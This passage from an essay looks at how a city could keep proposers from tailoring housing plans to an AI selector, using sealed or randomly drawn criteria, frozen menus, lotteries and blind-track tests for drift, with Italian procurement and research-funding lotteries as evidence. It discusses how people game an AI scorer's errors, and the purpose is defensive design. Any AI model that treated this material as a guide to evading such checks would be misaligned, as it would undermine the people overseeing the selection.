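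The sealed file exists while people are writing proposals, so an official could pass it to one developer. The city could limit the damage from a leak by sealing several acceptable rules and drawing one at random after the deadline. EU procurement law would prevent this in an ordinary tender, where authorities must publish the weights in advance. Italy has used a draw for the narrower purpose of deciding which bids look too low.

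### The Italian draw

A firm that bids too low for a public contract may be unable to finish the work. When price alone decided a contract, Article 97(2) of Italy's 2016 procurement code required authorities to examine any bid whose discount reached a calculated threshold (quoted in Consiglio di Stato, 2017, a judgment of the country's highest administrative court). The code listed five methods of calculating the threshold, according to ANCE's *Appalti pubblici* (2018), a notice from the national builders' association. The responsible official or the evaluation committee had to draw one of the methods by lot during the tender, so that bidders could not work out the parameters in advance.

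The 2023 code makes the draw optional. Authorities that automatically exclude abnormally low bids may either name the method in the tender documents or draw it when they evaluate the bids, after bidding has closed. ANCE Enna's *Appalti metodo c chiarimenti esclusione automatica in caso di offerta anomala* (2024) quotes the new text.

Some of the methods were ambiguous. One of the 2016 methods lowered the average discount by its first decimal digit if that digit was odd. Bosetti e Gatti (2016) pointed out that an average of 10.50 could give a threshold of 9.975 (5% lower) or 5.5 (5 points lower), and preferred the first reading. ANCE reports that judges also disagreed about which bids to count when making this correction, until a ruling in August 2018 limited the count to bids left after the extreme ones were removed. The anti-corruption authority ANAC (2024) clarified that one method under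 the 2023 code does not automatically exclude a bid exactly at the threshold.

Anyone who interprets a rule after the bids are opened can see which firm each reading would help. Scoring instructions in ordinary language would be much more ambiguous than these formulas, so the city should seal some scored examples along with the instructions.

The closest evidence on how bidders respond to a draw comes from an earlier scheme in the Alpine region of Valle d'Aosta. *Sophisticated Bidders in Beauty-Contest Auctions* (Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi, 2018) studies public works auctions there in which each firm offered a percentage discount and the winner was the firm whose discount was closest to a kind of average of all the bids. A fixed formula set the winning threshold until 2006, when the region added a random draw, held after the bids were in. If the old formula gave a threshold of 20% and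 the lowest bids that counted were around 10%, the draw would put the new threshold between about 15.5% and 19.5%.

Most firms bid near the top of the range under the fixed formula, and most bid in the lower half under the draw. But they also learned to bid strategically under the draw. In the researchers' model, the best target was the bottom of the range of possible thresholds. Across 1,501 bids in 28 auctions, a firm with twice as strong a record of good bidding under the draw came 23% to 30% closer to that target. Skill acquired under the fixed formula didn't help once the researchers accounted for experience with the draw.

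A draw can therefore make old expertise less useful, but bidders can still act strategically because they know what the authority might draw. Suppose the city publishes five possible weights for new homes: 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. A proposer who wants the highest average score would write for a weight of 50%. If all five rules overrate average waiting time, the draw offers no protection against Plan A. Keeping the five rules sealed until the draw would make them harder to target. A policy has many more features than a bid, which is a single number, so proposers would probably find a drawn rule harder to exploit than the Italian bidders did.

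Galavotti and colleagues also cite Conley and Decarolis's 2016 finding that cartels probably affected at least 30% of another sample of Italian average-bid auctions. Cartel members can coordinate their bids to move the average. A quantilizer's cutoff similarly depends on every submission, so proposers could move it with clones or blank forms even if they knew nothing about the criteria.

### Using old documents as a menu

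A city can get much the same effect as a surprise freeze by taking its housing policies from documents written before a cut-off date, such as party manifestos, replies to past consultations and research papers. The authors can't have written them for this selector, but they did write them to please somebody. Parties want votes, and researchers may recommend what their funders hope to hear.

These motives make the documents less honest, but they are less dangerous than tailoring proposals to the selector. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the harm comes from proposers who favour plans that the selector overrates. Authors who have never heard of the selector can't do this deliberately. But a language model trained on human writing may rate highly the same rhetoric that impressed voters, so it could make some of the same errors.

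Another problem is that some consultation replies are opening bids in a negotiation. A landlords' association that hopes to change one clause of a tenancy law might ask the city to repeal the entire law. A selector that took the reply literally could choose repeal, which even the association never expected.

Many old documents are also too vague to carry out. If a manifesto promises more homes near railway stations, someone has to choose the stations, and that person becomes a new proposer who knows about the AI. The city could use only documents detailed enough to carry out as they stand, but this would probably exclude most manifestos.

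Officials can also influence the result by choosing which documents to use. The city should therefore commit to its sources and cut-off date before anyone scores the documents. A date just before the city's announcement might not be early enough, since some people may already have been writing for other AI readers. A cut-off before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude nearly all of that writing, but every document would now be about four years old.

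### What a frozen menu costs

If 15% of proposals go out of date each year, 52% (0.85⁴) remain usable after four years and 20% after ten. To get 1,000 usable proposals from a four-year-old archive, the city would need to start with about 1,900 and recognize the stale ones. A plan to convert an office block is clearly useless if the block is gone, but a plan that depends on old interest rates may still look sound. With 1,000 proposals and q = 0.1, each proposal that has become disastrous with age adds one percentage point to the bound on the probability of disaster.

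A frozen menu also excludes ideas that people have had since it closed, such as a cheaper building method, and the selector can't add them. This matters more for new problems. An archive may contain many good plans for bus lanes but none for a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the archive closed.

A freeze also prevents proposers from correcting their mistakes. If a charity discovers after the criteria are public that it left out the cost of lifts, it has a good reason to amend its plan, but a developer could use the same opportunity to tailor its proposal to the criteria. A sealed freeze can allow corrections after the deadline, until the seal is opened, provided the other proposals also stay private until then.

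### Why the second round is harder

After the first round, everyone knows that an AI makes the selection, and anyone can read the criteria it used. The city can seal new criteria for the next round, but if the old ones reflected what the city values, the new ones will be similar, and proposers can use last year's as a guide.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of rules that change the population they are applied to. In strategic settings, it starts with a baseline population that exists before any rule is applied, and each rule then produces its own population. The menu from a surprise freeze is close to a baseline, but the first year's rule partly shapes the next year's menu.

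As Podimata explains, this theory assumes a limit on how abruptly the population can respond instead of modelling what each person wants, which is useful for a city that doesn't know all its proposers' motives. In the original version, the population's response depends on the rule's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes it depend on the model's predictions instead, which fits an AI selector better because proposers respond to scores rather than parameters.

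A common way to deal with a changing population is to refit the rule to each new set of data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

- ε is the most the population can shift when the rule changes by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) can change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that the data identify the best rule more sharply.

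A change in this year's rule changes the next refitted rule by at most εβ/γ times as much. If this ratio is below 1, refitting converges on a single rule. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, the distance from that rule at least halves with each refit. If the ratio is 1 or more, refitting may never converge.

Frankel and Kartik's model of padded forecasts can illustrate both outcomes. In the earlier example, skill at padding had a variance of 2. Suppose the first menu comes from a surprise freeze, so its forecasts are honest and the best weight is 1. Each year after that, the city announces the weight that would have worked best on the previous year's forecasts, and proposers pad their forecasts in response to it.

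| Year | Weight if skill has a variance of 2 | Weight if skill has a variance of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Long run | 0.59 | Alternates between 0.15 and 0.85 |

The second year is the worst in both cases. With a variance of 2, the average squared error rises from 0 in the frozen round to 2, twice what it would be if the city ignored forecasts. The city could therefore draw the wrong lesson from a very successful first round, because the rule that works best for honest proposals relies on what proposers will learn to fake. With a variance of 8, the error still averages 2.5 in the long run, so the city would do better to ignore forecasts.

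Perdomo and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulation based on data from 18,357 people in a credit-scoring dataset. The simulated loan applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Refitting settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, but did not settle when they were easy. Writing tools make proposals easy to change, so annual refitting may not settle for a policy menu either.

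Refitting can also settle on a rule that isn't the best available. The weight of 0.59, for instance, is above the best weight, 0.50. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the settled rule is close to the best one when the population responds weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which the settled rule can be arbitrarily far from the best, and another in which refitting converges on a rule that maximizes the error.

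The city might not notice this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable rule as one that the data it produces can't show to be suboptimal. A city that used a weight of 0.59 would find each year that 0.59 fitted the new forecasts best. To discover the problem, it would have to try a different weight or look at proposals from people who weren't responding to the rule, such as people who didn't know it.

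Real proposers are probably harder to deal with than the theory suggests. The theory assumes that the same rule always produces the same population, but a consultancy that has studied a selector for five years will exploit it better than it did in the first year. Refitting also requires the city to learn how each policy turned out, which it can't do for the ones it rejected.

The city can postpone these problems by reusing its first frozen menu. The first draw removes only one of the 1,000 proposals, and publishing the criteria can't change the other 999. If 15% go out of date each year, about 520 will still be usable after four years. The city could add new proposals each year but cap their combined share of the base weight. With q = 0.1, a 2% cap would limit their total chance of winning to 20%, however well their authors had learned to write for the selector.

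## Selecting by lottery

Proposers who know the criteria will write for them only if it pays. A city that can't keep its criteria secret or its menu frozen can still lower the reward for crafting, and one way is to leave part of the decision to chance. It can randomize:

- *the winner*, as a quantilizer does when it draws one of the top 100 proposals;
- *the criteria*, as Italian authorities did when they drew a formula after bidding closed;
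- *scrutiny*, by drawing some proposals for people to examine closely.

Choosing the winner at random makes a very high score less valuable. Choosing the criteria at random makes it harder for proposers to know what will score highly, and scrutinizing proposals at random makes it riskier to mislead the selector to get a high score.

### What a place in the draw is worth

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million if the city chose its plan from a menu of 1,000. The table shows what the developer gains by moving up the ranking if every other proposal stays where it is.

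| Change in rank | Top score wins | City draws from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 1 | $10,000,000 | $0 |
| From 101 to 100 | $0 | $100,000 |
| From 500 to 1 | $10,000,000 | $100,000 |

With a draw among the top hundred plans, the most a proposer can gain by crafting its plan is a hundredth of what it would be if the top plan always won. But the proposer gets that gain by passing the cut-off for the draw, which more proposers can do than finish first. A small firm that expects rivals to outspend it may not try for first place, whereas a developer who expects to rank about 101st needs only a slight improvement to enter the draw. If ten days of crafting at $1,000 a day would be enough, the developer would pay $10,000 for a place worth $100,000.

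A wider draw makes each place worth less. With q = 0.5, there are 500 places worth $20,000 each. But the places are always worth $10 million in total, so a wider draw may not reduce what proposers as a group spend on crafting.

### Letting the odds rise gradually

A place in the draw matters so much at the cut-off because a proposal's chance of selection rises there from zero to 1%. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) study such jumps in research funding in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. Suppose a funder has two awards for eight proposals. It funds the best one outright and draws between the next two for the second award. If one reviewer adds a point to the fourth proposal's score and this brings it into the draw, its chance rises from zero to a third, and the chance of each of its two rivals falls from a half to a third. With real reviews from two machine learning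 conferences, changing a single review by one point could shift a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under two existing lottery designs.

Their alternative, the clipped linear lottery, gives proposals below some score no chance and makes those above some higher score certain to win. Between the two, the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the score. The paper takes the scores as given, so it doesn't cover applicants who craft their proposals, but the housing example can show how they might respond.

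Suppose, for simplicity, that a plan's odds of selection fall evenly with rank, from 1% for the top plan to zero at about rank 200. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds because no plan has more than a 1% chance. Each step up in rank is now worth $500, so moving from rank 101 to 100 gains $500 instead of $100,000, and moving from 50 to 1 gains $24,500 instead of nothing.

Whether gradual odds reduce crafting depends on its cost. If moving a plan up one rank costs $600, nobody gains by paying under the gradual odds. Under the sharp cut-off, 166 proposers would gain, because even the plan at rank 266 could reach the top 100 for less than $100,000. But if crafting costs $400 a rank, the gradual odds give everyone in the top 200 a reason to climb as high as they can, including the 100 who would already be in the draw under the sharp cut-off.

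Cheaper crafting therefore requires flatter odds. The next table gives the steepest straight-line odds at which nobody gains by crafting.

| Cost of moving up one rank | Plans with a chance of winning | Top plan's chance | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 200 | 1% | 67 |
| $50 | 632 | 0.32% | 211 |
| $20 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 333 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 |

If the city draws evenly from the top 100 proposals, the winner's average rank is about 50. If a writing tool cut the cost of crafting from $500 a rank to $50, the city would have to accept a much lower-ranked winner to keep crafting unprofitable. If crafting cost nothing, only a blind draw would remove the incentive to craft.

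### Why a lottery can beat a fixed rule

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study a version of strategic classification in which people differ in a single feature, such as a test score, and the decision-maker announces a chance of acceptance for each value of it. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost of manipulation to qualified people. They prove that, under mild conditions on the costs, at least one rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to manipulate, because changing the feature never raises the chance of acceptance by more than the change costs.

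The proof starts from any rule and takes what each person would get from their best manipulation, minus the effort it requires. A new rule accepts each person with that probability if they change nothing. Nobody gains by manipulating under the new rule. Qualified people's chances fall by no more than the effort they save, and the new rule accepts unqualified people no more often than the old one did.

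For example, suppose half the plans a city receives are sound, and disguising an unsound plan as a sound one costs a developer half of what acceptance is worth. If the city accepts every plan that looks sound, developers will disguise all the unsound ones and the city will be right half the time. It would do no better by rejecting everything. Suppose instead that it accepts every plan that looks sound and a random half of those that look unsound. A disguise then raises a plan's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is worth exactly what the disguise costs, so developers have no reason to use one. The city is right 75% of the time, though it must accept half the unsound plans to keep developers from disguising them.

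This arrangement is hard to sustain because, once every plan is honest, the city can see which ones are sound and would do better to drop the lottery. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. If proposers expect the city to drop the lottery, they will go back to disguising their plans. The city therefore has to commit to the odds before the deadline and hold the draw in public.

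Another option is to make the information noisier. Braverman and Garg give examples in which a decision-maker who sees only a blurred version of the feature makes more accurate decisions, because manipulation no longer reliably changes the result. In some of them, the noise also removes a difference in accuracy between two equally qualified groups with different manipulation costs. A city could do something similar by giving the selector ratings in broad bands instead of full documents. The city would find this promise easier to keep, since it can't use details it never collected. But the examples have only one feature, and noise also hides real differences between plans.

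Braverman and Garg also point out that the right odds depend on how many decision-makers a person can apply to. If fifty cities share one selector and the prize in each is $10 million, a trick that lifts a developer from just below the cut-off into all fifty draws is worth $5 million. Each city might think its lottery has made crafting unprofitable even though the combined reward is still large.

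### Drawing the criteria before proposers respond

Italian authorities drew their formula by lot after the bids were in. In some cases it is better to draw the rule before bidding and tell everyone which one was drawn.

Suppose a city wants evidence that a developer can carry out its plan, and any one of ten documents would do. Honest developers can produce any of the ten but have time to prepare only one. Each dishonest developer can forge only one particular document. If the city asks for the same document every year, developers who can forge it will apply. If it picks the document at random after the plans arrive, honest and dishonest developers each have a 10% chance of having the right one, so the test doesn't separate them. If it picks at random first and announces the choice, all the honest developers can supply the document, but only about a tenth of the dishonest ones can.

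Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, prove a similar result for a decision-maker who learns over many rounds. If the decision-maker draws a rule at random and shows it to people before they respond, it can do almost as well in the long run as the best fixed rule. If it draws the rule after they respond, an opponent who chooses which people appear can make it do several times worse than the best fixed rule. For instance, when each person can switch freely to any of ten other sets of features, the decision-maker can make five times as many mistakes.

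This is consistent with Braverman and Garg, because their decision-maker already knows how qualifications and costs are distributed. But a lottery may not protect a city that is still learning about its proposers. A quantilizer draws its winner after everyone has responded, so it resembles the worse case.

The advantage of drawing first also depends on who can enter after the draw. If dishonest developers can wait for the announcement, only those who can forge the chosen document will apply. The city should therefore close registration, draw the requirement, and give registered proposers time to meet it. The theorem also relies on past-decision feedback, which a city usually lacks.

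### Lower odds for plans that pay their authors more

A lottery can also discourage proposers from holding back their best idea. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, a regulator got better mergers by forbidding some acceptable ones. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) instead let the chooser accept a project with some probability. The chooser doesn't know which projects the proposer has, and wants to limit its regret, the gap between the best available project and the one it gets. When the proposer may submit only one project, the chooser minimizes its worst possible regret by always accepting a project that is valuable enough to it, and accepting any other project with a probability that falls as the proposer's gain rises.

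Suppose a developer has a tower plan that would earn it $10 million and a courtyard plan that would earn it $4 million but is much better for the city. If the city would accept either, the developer submits the tower. If the city would accept the tower only 40% of the time, the developer expects $4 million from either plan and no longer has a reason to hide the courtyard. But a developer who has only the tower will be rejected 60% of the time, even if the tower is worth building.

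Letting the developer submit both plans reduces this waste. Suppose the tower is worth 2 to the city and the courtyard 6, and the city would accept the tower half the time if it were the only plan submitted. The developer then expects $5 million, and the city expects a value of 1. If the developer submits both, the city can choose the tower with probability 1/6 and the courtyard with probability 5/6. The developer still expects $5 million, but the city's expected value rises to about 5.3, because it gets the courtyard in cases where it would have rejected the tower and got nothing. In Guo and Shmaya's model, allowing two projects protects the chooser against the worst case just as well as allowing any number.

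If the city always chose the courtyard, the developer would leave it out. But choosing by lottery is hard to promise, because the city would sometimes have to build a tower even though the same developer had offered a better plan.

The model has one proposer, who can hide projects but can't misrepresent them, so it doesn't cover errors in the selector's score. The city would also have to know how much each plan would earn its author. With that information, it could adjust the odds in a competition so that each plan's place in the draw was worth about the same to its author. A plan that would earn its author $10 million might get a 0.1% chance and one that would earn $1 million a 1% chance, so each place would be worth $10,000. Developers would then have a reason to understate their profits, and a landlords' association might not be able to estimate its gain in dollars.

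### How much effort a lottery saves

The best-developed argument for funding research by lottery is that it saves researchers time on applications. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model researchers who decide how much work to put into a proposal, assuming that better ideas are easier to write up well. If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, all funded researchers write to the same standard, which is just high enough that the researcher with the best unfunded idea doesn't find it worthwhile to match. If the funder instead draws winners from a larger pool of top proposals, the best idea outside the pool is weaker, so its author gives up sooner and the standard falls.

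The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas for perfect ranking to its main numerical example, where projects are worth between 0.25 and 1. All are per funded project.

| Share admitted to the draw | Average value | Wasted effort | Wasted effort if winning also brings a private reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (best of 1,000 wins) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
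| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The single-winner contest funds the best project but wastes almost as much as the project is worth. Drawing from the top half funds weaker projects but leaves science better off. With a private reward, such as a promotion, only the widest of the three draws does more good than harm. The number of awards doesn't affect these figures, because when there are fewer awards, a place in the draw is worth less and researchers put in proportionally less effort.

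Gross and Bergstrom chose the numbers as an illustration and did not fit them to data. A city that cares much more about the policy it gets than about its proposers' time would prefer the first row. The model also leaves out gaming, because it assumes that extra effort never helps a worse idea overtake a better one. If effort could do that, as when work raises a housing plan's score without improving the plan, it would be harmful as well as wasteful.

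In 2014 an Australian medical research funder halved the length of its application, but researchers spent more time applying. This fits the idea that effort depends on the prize and the competition rather than on the length of the form. Applicants who underestimate the role of luck may also work too hard, so a city should tell proposers plainly what their odds are.

### What existing funding lotteries show

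*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the two main designs in use. New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began using a lottery in 2013, and the British Academy set a minimum standard and give every proposal that meets it an equal chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal and finds the score of the lowest-ranked proposal it could afford to fund. It funds proposals whose range lies entirely above that score, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and draws at random from the rest.

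The Swiss lottery probably changes few applicants' incentives, because it decides few cases. When Goldberg and colleagues reconstructed a 2020 round with 353 proposals, the method funded 28% outright and sent about 13 to a draw, each with a 54% chance of funding. Oddly, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 reduced some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%.

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that if a funder knows exactly how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well as any lottery. But the proof assumes the proposals don't depend on how the funder selects, so it doesn't count against a lottery meant to change what people submit.

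For funders without such knowledge, they designed a method called MERIT, which maximizes the number of truly top proposals the funder can expect to pick in the worst case. When a city is choosing one policy, MERIT gives every plan that could be the best an equal chance. If the top plan scores 92 and every score could be off by 3, any plan that scores at least 86 enters the draw. More plans can enter when the scores are less certain, but this could reward vagueness. A plan that might be worth anything from 60 to 90 would have the same chance as one that is certainly worth about 90, so a proposer with a weak plan might gain by making it hard to judge.

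*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent evaluation. It studies a German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching and held its lottery before any review. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters. It chose 500 applicants by lottery to write full proposals, received 461, and funded 152 after peer review.

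- *Cost*: Luebber and colleagues estimate that writing, reviewing and administration cost €4.19 million, 68% less than if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The estimate relies on surveys, and only 939 applicants answered the first one.
- *Who applied*: Women's share of applicants rose from 40.8% in 2022 to 45.1% in 2024, and their share of awards from 38.0% to 47.4%. The foundation had used a first-come, first-served system in 2022, so the comparison isn't with an ordinary competition.
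- *Quality*: On average, reviewers rated the full proposals about as good as they had expected.

The British Academy extended its lottery trial in 2025 after the diversity of applicants and award holders increased, according to a notice that Goldberg and colleagues cite.

These measurements don't show whether applicants changed what they wrote. Costs may have fallen because people crafted their proposals less, or only because fewer people wrote full ones. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on an outline of about a page, even though a lottery decided which outlines went forward. That is a small sign that habits persist, though some of the time probably went into developing the idea. A city could learn more by running a small randomized trial, like the one suggested for AI and human judges, to compare a lottery with a top-score rule.

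A city could also use the German order of events to randomize scrutiny. It would draw one plan from the top 100, have experts examine it closely, and draw again if they find that it misled the selector. If the experts would catch a hidden harmful clause 80% of the time, a place in the draw gained by hiding such a clause would be worth $20,000 instead of $100,000. The city would usually have to examine only one or two plans. This wouldn't deter a proposer who openly exploits an error in the selector's values, unless the experts are also allowed to reject a plan for being bad policy.

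### What a lottery costs

If a lottery's odds rise slowly enough with score to discourage cheap crafting, an excellent plan can be likely to lose. Suppose one plan scores 100, the other 999 score 0, and raising a score by one point costs $10,000. To make crafting unprofitable, the city can let each extra point add at most 0.1 percentage points to a plan's chance of winning. The excellent plan then has about a 10% chance. The lower bound that Goldberg and colleagues prove for smooth lotteries implies that any rule this gradual has a similar loss in the worst case. Real menus are seldom this lopsided, and the loss is small when many plans are nearly as good as the best.

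Lotteries also encourage proposers to submit more entries. Even without clones, a developer with five different plans in the top 100 has a 5% chance of winning, worth $500,000, so it may write five passable plans instead of one good one. Giving each proposer a single share of the base weight removes most of this incentive. Short entry forms also increase the number of entries, and the German foundation received more outlines in its second lottery year than in its first. Some of the extra entries may come from people who would never have risked weeks of work on a full proposal, which helps if the city wants ideas from outside the usual firms.

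People find lotteries difficult to accept, and this may be the hardest drawback to reduce. In the German survey, applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred the lottery overall, but only 35% favoured it on fairness and 25% on the quality of the projects it would fund. These applicants were competing for grants they could do without. A tenant whose home the city will demolish has a stronger complaint if the city admits it was equally prepared to carry out 99 other plans. A research funder also makes many awards, so good and bad luck tend to even out across its portfolio, while a city that draws one housing policy has no other draws to offset a bad result.

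The Swiss funder defends its lottery as a way to choose between proposals of similar quality. A city could say the same only if its top 100 plans are close in quality. If the top plan scores 95 and the city draws one that scores 70, residents will ask why it didn't choose the better plan, and they may not be satisfied to hear that the lottery discourages consultancies from tailoring their proposals. The city could partly address this by first removing any plan that a rival beats on every criterion, and then holding the draw. In the earlier example with five unrelated criteria, about 157 of the 1,000 plans would remain. The city could then truthfully say that no rejected plan was better than the winner on every criterion.

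## Detecting drift with a sample gathered blind

A lottery or a sealed rule may reduce crafting, but the city still won't know how much crafting remains. To measure it, the city needs a reference sample of proposals from people who were not writing for the selector. It can gather one every year by making the randomized trial suggested earlier part of the main competition, with some proposers writing for an AI and others for a human panel. Those who write for the panel form the *blind track*, and they gain nothing by studying the AI.

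### Setting up the two tracks

Suppose 1,000 proposers register for the next housing competition.

1. Before anyone writes a proposal, the city assigns 120 proposers at random to the blind track and the other 880 to the AI track.
2. It tells each proposer truthfully who will judge their proposal.
3. Both tracks open and close on the same days and use the same form.
4. The selector ranks the AI track, and the city draws one plan from the top tenth. The panel ranks the blind track without seeing any AI scores, and the city draws one plan from its top tenth.
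5. A public draw decides which of the two plans the city carries out, with a 12% chance for the panel's plan and an 88% chance for the selector's.
6. After the decision, the selector scores the blind-track proposals as well, and the city compares the two pools.

With these odds, the average proposer in either track has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The panel also has to use the same kind of draw as the selector. If it took its favourite plan, blind-track proposers would be competing for first place, and the city couldn't tell whether they wrote differently because of the judge or the prize.

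The panel must actually make the choice. If a city saved money by announcing a panel but letting the AI choose, the test might work once. After proposers found out, those promised a panel would write for the AI too, and the two pools would look alike however much drift there was. Unlike Almog and colleagues in the caption experiment, a city can't keep people in one track from knowing about the other, so it also has to convince blind-track proposers that AI scores won't affect them. It could do this by publishing the panel's ranking before the AI scores anything in that track.

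### Keeping the pools comparable

If proposers chose their own track, the pools could differ even if nobody adapted their plans to the selector. Suppose 300 consultancies write plans that score 70 and 700 amateurs write plans that score 50, whoever judges them. If 240 consultancies and 260 amateurs choose the AI, that track averages 59.6 and the panel's track averages 52.4. The 7.2-point gap comes entirely from who chose which judge. Random assignment gives both tracks the same mix of proposers, apart from chance differences.

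The city also needs to collect both pools over the same period. Last year's proposals, or a menu closed in advance, could serve as a reference sample, but interest rates, local news and writing tools may have changed since people wrote them.

Even with random assignment, word of the selector can reach the blind track in several ways:

- A consultancy writes for clients in both tracks and gives them the same template.
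- Proposers who wrote for the AI last year keep their habits.
- People in the blind track copy published winners from the AI track.
- Proposers don't believe that a panel will decide.

The city can reduce the first problem by assigning each consultancy and all its clients to the same track. It can also ask proposers, after they submit, who they thought would read their work. It shouldn't discard those who guess wrong, because the rest might no longer be comparable with the other track. Leaks usually make the pools more alike, so a small difference between them is weak evidence that proposers have not responded to the AI.

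### What to compare

| Comparison | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of registered proposers who submit | One judge discourages people from entering |
| Scores from the selector | Proposers have learned what raises the score, or have guessed wrongly |
| Topics | Proposers avoid subjects they think a judge dislikes |
| Length | Proposers think a judge rewards detail or brevity |
| Similarity between proposals | Clones, shared templates or heavy use of one writing tool |
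| Link between score and independent ratings | The score is a better guide to quality in one pool than in the other |

The first thing to check is the share of people in each track who submit a proposal. If 90% of the blind track submits but only 70% of the AI track does, the selector has changed the menu by discouraging some people from submitting, and the remaining comparisons are between two groups that were filtered differently.

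The city can measure similarity by having a program find each proposal's closest match in the same pool. A pool of 880 will contain closer matches than a pool of 120 by chance alone, so the program should compare samples of equal size.

For the last comparison, people who know the subject rate proposals from both tracks, mixed together and unlabeled. The panel's ratings can't be used because the panel saw only one track. If the correlation between score and rating is 0.6 in the blind pool and 0.3 in the AI pool, the selector's score is probably less informative about proposals written for the selector. But a correlation can also be lower because the proposals in one pool are closer in quality, so the city should check how widely the ratings vary in each pool.

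### Two tests for drift

Two pools will always differ a little by chance. A *two-sample test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one the city found. For example, four blind-track plans might score 52, 55, 58 and 61, while four AI-track plans score 57, 63, 66 and 70.

1. Subtract one average from the other. The gap is 64 − 56.5 = 7.5.
2. Mix the eight scores and divide them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways.
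3. Count the divisions with a gap of at least 7.5 in either direction. There are 6.
4. Divide 6 by 70, which gives 8.6%.

Researchers usually treat a result below 5% as significant, so eight proposals aren't enough to establish drift here. With hundreds of proposals, a computer tries several thousand random divisions instead of every possible one. The same steps work for length or for the share of plans on a topic. If the city assigned a consultancy's clients as a group, the computer must keep them together in each division.

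A *classifier test* can find differences that nobody thought to measure.

1. Remove anything that openly identifies the track, such as a greeting to the panel.
2. Take 100 proposals from each pool and set aside half of each.
3. Train a program on the remaining 100 to guess which track a proposal came from.
4. Have the program guess the tracks of the 100 proposals set aside.

Flipping a coin would get about 50 right, and 59 or more less than 5% of the time. If the program does that well, the pools differ, and the city can examine which words or features it relied on. The difference may be trivial, such as a file format that only one office used. To check the test itself, the city can train the program to separate two random halves of the blind pool. If it repeatedly beats chance, something is wrong with the test. A poor result on the real task doesn't rule out drift, because a better program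 or more examples might have found it.

Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If the city made all six comparisons in the table at the 5% level and they were independent, it would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. It should therefore name its main comparison in advance.

### How many proposals the city needs

Suppose the main comparison is the share of proposals that score above a fixed threshold, which 10% of blind-track proposals and 20% of AI-track proposals would exceed in the long run. With 200 proposals in each pool, the standard error of the gap (its typical size of chance variation) is

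√(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The true gap of 10 points is about 2.8 standard errors. A measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will detect a true gap of this size about 80% of the time (80% power). Detecting smaller gaps requires many more proposals.

| Share above the threshold, blind track | Share above the threshold, AI track | Proposals needed in each pool |
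|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 830 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |

The pools can be different sizes. A city with 1,000 proposers can detect the rise from 10% to 20% with about 120 in the blind track and 880 in the AI track, which is why the example used those numbers.

The third row describes the earlier menu with 50 high-scoring crafted proposals, which raised the bound on disaster from 1% to 11% but would raise the share above the threshold by only 4.5 points. A city with 1,000 proposers would need several years of data to detect that increase reliably. A blind track can therefore miss drift large enough to ruin the safety guarantee.

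Leaks increase the number of proposals the city needs. If 30% of proposers in the blind track write as if for the selector, 13% of the track's proposals will exceed the threshold instead of 10%, and the city will need about 440 proposals in each pool instead of 200. Comparing correlations takes fewer proposals if the drop is large. Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 takes about 110 in each pool, but detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 takes about 760, and raters have to read all of them.

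Rare dangers are even harder to detect. If experts examine 300 proposals and find no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a menu with that rate would produce 300 safe proposals in a row about 5% of the time. With q = 0.1, a 1% rate would allow a 10% risk of disaster. The city would need roughly 1,000 proposals in each pool to detect that the 50 crafted proposals had raised the disaster rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

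### What happened to school test scores

The best-studied parallel comes from schools. Several American states rewarded or penalized schools for their students' results on a state test. To find out whether rising scores meant that students had learned more, researchers compared scores on the state tests with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools. *Score inflation* is a rise in scores that exceeds the real gain in learning.

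*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) explains how a good test can produce inflated scores. Suppose a magazine tests internship applicants on 40 words, chosen to represent the thousands they might know. If someone teaches every applicant those 40 words first, they will all score well, but the scores will no longer measure vocabulary. A selector's criteria are a similar sample of what makes a policy good.

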